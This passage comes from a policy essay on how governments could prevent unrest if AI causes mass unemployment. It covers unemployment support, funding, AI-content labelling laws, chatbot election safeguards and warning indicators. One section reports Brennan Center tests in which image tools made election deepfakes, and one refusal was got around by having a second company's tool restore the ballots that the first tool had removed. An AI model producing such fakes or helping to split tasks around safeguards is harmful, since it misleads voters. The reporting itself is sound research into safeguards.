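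Most of the extra incidents were riots, demonstrations and strikes, which governments usually survive. The effect appeared only in full democracies, and mainly in countries with more telephones. But Ponticelli and Voth's 2011 version of *Austerity and anarchy* reported similar effects in democracies and autocracies, and no added effect from the media, so neither finding looks secure. That version also found that governments quickly reversed cuts that led to unrest. France did this in 1995, when weeks of strikes forced the prime minister, Alain Juppé, to drop his pension reforms.

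Germany shows how cuts can help extremists win votes. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021) used voting data from about 1,000 districts and 100 cities to study the spending cuts and tax rises that Chancellor Heinrich Brüning imposed between 1930 and 1932. A one-standard-deviation increase in austerity was associated with a rise of a quarter to half a standard deviation in the Nazi vote share. The link also held between neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, where the economy was similar but the budget cuts differed. Where health spending fell more, death rates were higher and the Nazi vote rose more.

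Tax rises did matter in Germany, possibly because of who paid them. Brüning raised income tax rates by a larger percentage for people on lower incomes. A government that taxed the owners of AI to support the unemployed would do the reverse.

The cuts also gave Nazi propagandists a real grievance to exploit. Twelve days after Brüning's last emergency decree, Hitler published a pamphlet predicting that the decree would help his party win. In another pamphlet, the Nazis promised to protect the social insurance system. A government that avoids such cuts therefore prevents hardship and gives propagandists one less grievance to exploit. But Germany could no longer borrow abroad after 1930, and a country in the same position during an AI crisis might have little choice but to make cuts.

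### Supporting people who lose their jobs

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time. The economists Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio found that workers in Brazil who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became 23% more likely to commit a crime. Unemployment benefits completely offset the increase, but only until they ran out. Crime is different from political violence, but the result suggests that how long support lasts matters as much as whether workers get it.

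Most American states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks. In November 2026, the average unemployed person had been looking for work for slightly longer than that. An automatic extension starts when a state's unemployment rate is high and well above its level in the previous two years. This rule suits recessions but fails in a long crisis. If unemployment reached 20% and stayed there, it would eventually no longer be above its level in the previous two years, and the extension could end while a fifth of the workforce still had no job. Congress had to loosen the rule in December 2010, when unemployment was above 9%.

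Wage insurance helps people who lose a job and find a new one that pays less. An American scheme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign competition paid half the difference between the old and new wage, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in later years. Such a scheme could help some of the people whose incomes fall while they keep working, the group that supported the Nazis most strongly. It would have to cover the self-employed to reach many of them, and it wouldn't help people who can't find work.

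Retraining has a mixed record. A large trial of American federal job programmes found that offering people money for training did not raise their earnings over the next 30 months. Programmes that work with employers to train people for particular industries have raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. But these programmes select their applicants carefully and prepare them for jobs that employers are struggling to fill. If AI cuts hiring across most office work, there will be fewer such jobs, and AI may be able to do the new tasks before people finish training for them.

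The most relevant test of cash payments is a trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund. From 2020 to 2023 it paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and, excluding the payments, earned roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year less. They felt less stressed and had more reliable access to food in the first year, but these benefits faded. The payments had little or no effect on their political views or on whether they voted.

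The trial eases the fear that people will stop working if they receive cash, but it is a poor guide to an economy without enough jobs. Employers were still hiring, and most recipients used the money to supplement a wage. Recipients knew the payments would end after three years, and nobody had to raise taxes to fund them. An unemployed accountant living on $1,000 a month would have lost most of her income and perhaps her social status too. The absence of political effects is ambiguous, because money that didn't change contented people's politics might still calm angry people.

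### Paying for it

If a fifth of the American workforce, about 34 million people, had no job, paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost the federal government about $1 trillion annually. That is a fifth of the $5.2 trillion it collected in the 2025 fiscal year. The government would also lose tax revenue. A 15% fall in income and payroll taxes, which supply 84% of its revenue, would cost it about another $650 billion.

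The total, about $1.7 trillion, is a third of current revenue. Borrowing all of it would roughly double the deficit, to around 12% of GDP. The United States ran deficits that large in 2020 and 2021, so it could probably afford this for a few years, but not indefinitely without new taxes or faster growth. Paying every American adult the trial's $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, before counting any lost taxes.

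Taxes on capital would raise money from profits, dividends and rising share prices, so revenue would hold up better if income moved from workers to owners. Companies can avoid some of these taxes by moving profits abroad. To limit this, more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum corporate tax of 15%. But in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

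A tax on AI use could charge companies for each token their models process or for the computing power they use. It would be fairly easy to collect from a few large providers, but harder to collect from firms that run open models on their own machines. It would also tax a hospital that uses AI to treat more patients as heavily as a call centre that uses it to replace staff. Raising $1 trillion a year from a 20% tax on AI sales would require $5 trillion in annual sales, about a sixth of the current American economy.

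A public wealth fund would make citizens part-owners of the companies that gain from AI. The government buys or receives shares, invests them and spends some of the returns. Norway tries to limit spending from its oil fund to about 3% of the fund's value a year. At that rate, providing $1 trillion a year would take a fund of about $33 trillion, more than the annual output of the United States. Alaska's fund, which dates from 1976, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. A fund is therefore useful only if a country starts it long before it needs the money, or gets a large share of AI companies cheaply.

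That second possibility is no longer purely theoretical. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that President Trump said he planned to meet the heads of major AI companies to discuss government investment in their firms. But a government that depends on dividends from AI companies has less reason to regulate them, much like states that depend on oil revenue.

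No large economy appears to have passed a tax on AI use or a dividend from AI profits by December 2026. Most of the new rules that have taken effect cover AI-made content.

### Marking and labelling AI content

Provenance marking records how a piece of content was made. One method attaches a signed record to the file, but a screenshot of the content won't include that record. Another method hides a pattern that software can detect, called a watermark, in an image, a recording or the word choices of a text. Watermarks are harder to remove, but editing or paraphrasing can damage them, and someone running an open model can often switch them off. A mark is good evidence that AI made something, but readers can't conclude much from a missing one.

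Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires AI-generated text, images, audio and video to be marked. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Large companies that break the rule can be fined €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

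People and organisations that use AI have a separate duty to label some content visibly. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* sets out this duty, which covers deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A party newspaper with a human editor could therefore publish AI-written propaganda without a label.

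Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not an organisation signs. A signatory list from the European Commission (2026) shows that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but not xAI or Midjourney.

Enforcement has barely begun. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), says the EU's common technical standards are unfinished and Poland opened the first fully established national enforcement office on 28 October. It also says the Act's rules on several kinds of high-risk AI will start in December 2027. These kinds include systems designed to influence how people vote, which matter more to the five-step argument than unmarked images do.

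California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect on 2 August, requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to mark their content and offer free detection tools. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that these duties cover images, video and audio but not text, and that lawmakers are already considering changes. The law therefore doesn't cover written conversations, which changed opinions more than single messages did in the British experiments. Congress has done less. In mid-2026, Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported that neither chamber had considered rules for AI images outside sexual abuse.

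Companies were slow to comply. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an audit of 13 companies after the new laws took effect. Seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that identified all the images from its own tool.

Even a label that everyone sees may not weaken propaganda. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling a policy message as AI-generated did not make it significantly less persuasive. Labels should help more when propaganda tries to make people believe something happened that didn't, provided people notice them. The Republican deepfake of James Talarico reading out his old posts had "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a corner, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

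### Chatbots that refuse lies but make fakes

AI companies can also train their models to reject falsehoods and refuse deceptive requests. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of these safeguards that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The researchers put false claims to six chatbots, drawing on the biographies and social media posts of people who deny election results. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual mistakes in their rebuttals.

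Other tests had broadly similar results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time, though two gave vague or hedged answers to about a fifth of them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported encouraging results for chatbots on 30 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, but found that some AI summaries in search engines deserved more caution.

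Rejecting a conspiracy theory is easier than getting every detail right. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. These results are compatible with the Brennan Center's. In one of its tests, Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election worker couldn't rig an election, but wrongly said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

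The safeguards for images were much worse. Every tool the Brennan Center tested produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most got it wrong, in some cases even about images they had made themselves. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026), the Brennan Center's follow-up after California's law took effect, found little improvement.

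Brennan Center's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026) repeated the image test in October, just before the midterms. Of the six image generators, only ChatGPT had clearly improved, now drawing cartoons instead of realistic scenes. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

Users can also get around a refusal by splitting the task between different companies' tools. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image tool, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Gemini then put the ballots back when the researchers asked it to edit the picture. OpenAI's progress suggests that companies could fix many of these weaknesses, but each company's safeguards protect the public only if its rivals have similar ones.

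Even perfect safeguards against falsehood would leave much of AI's persuasive power intact, since lying added little to it in the British experiments.

### Finding coordinated accounts

A fake campaign is easier to recognise from how its accounts behave than from any one post. Social media companies look for accounts that share devices or payment details, appeared at about the same time, or keep promoting the same material together. AI personas can vary their writing, but if they share a goal, they may still show patterns in whom they reply to and when.

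AI companies can sometimes catch an operation earlier. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 invented stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. OpenAI stopped the operation, but some outlets had published the stories before OpenAI reported it. OpenAI could see the operation only because the operatives used its service, so it would probably have missed the same work done with an open model.

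No single company can detect all propaganda, so it helps if companies and governments share what they find. In the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center says the US federal government has withdrawn its support for sharing information about election threats and no longer offers many of the free services and training it used to. He adds that many election officials wouldn't accept the help if it came back, because they no longer trust the federal government.

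### Giving people a say

Abrams argues that people are more likely to turn to violence over AI when elected officials ignore their concerns. In the surveys she cites, 17% of Americans trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about AI. She wants politicians to respond to public concerns, loosen their ties with technology companies and limit intelligence gathering to signs of violent intent. When she wrote in June 2026, fourteen states were considering pauses on building data centres.

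This is plausible, but Abrams doesn't test it. A local vote on data centres might have reassured some of Ron Gibson's neighbours in Indianapolis, but it would have done little to reassure the man accused of attacking Altman's home, who feared human extinction. There have also been too few attacks to compare places that gave people a say with places that didn't.

There is better evidence that participation makes decisions seem fairer. In a 2010 study of 49 Indonesian villages, the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned some to choose local projects by direct vote and others to choose them at meetings. Both methods led to much the same projects overall, but people in the villages that voted were considerably more satisfied with them. However, the losers would lose more in a national decision about who owns AI than in a village's choice between a road and a well. And if officials consult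 people but ignore what they want, people might conclude that peaceful complaint is useless.

### Remedies that backfire

In a 2024 experiment with nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling headlines "AI-generated" made people see them as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Many participants took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article without human help, so a more precise label might do less damage.

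Rules against false speech also give power to whoever decides what is false. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections, and its first target was an opposition politician's Facebook post. Hitler inherited the control of radio that the German republic had used against the Nazis. Marking rules carry less of this risk because they require companies to say how content was made, and officials don't have to judge whether it is true. U.S. courts limit stronger measures. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, ruling that it violated free speech.

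Economic remedies also carry political risks. A generous benefit for unemployed people only may anger people who earn little more by working, and propagandists could exploit that resentment. Paying everyone avoids this but costs about three times as much in the American example.

### Early-warning signs

A government needs to know early whether these measures are working. Nobody has established what level of any indicator comes before a breakdown, so the last column of the table below is a judgement based on past experience.

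| Indicator | Data source | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Average time unemployed Americans have been looking for work | Current Population Survey | More than 40 weeks, close to the record set in 2011 |
| Share of people on unemployment benefits who use up their full entitlement | US Department of Labor claims records | More than half, as in 2010 |
| Cuts in government spending | OECD national accounts | More than 3% of GDP in a year |
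| Tax revenue | OECD revenue statistics | Revenue falls while GDP grows |
| Satisfaction with democracy among unemployed people | European Social Survey | A faster fall than among people with jobs |
| Protests against the government | GDELT, a database that collects events from news reports automatically | A rise that lasts for months in several regions |
| Spread of false political claims | NewsGuard's tracker | Each claim appears in many more places |

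The last two measures are the least reliable. A flood of AI-written news could make GDELT record more protests even if the actual number hadn't changed. NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, but EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that the tracker doesn't show whether AI produced them all. The tracker also can't show how many people believed the claims.
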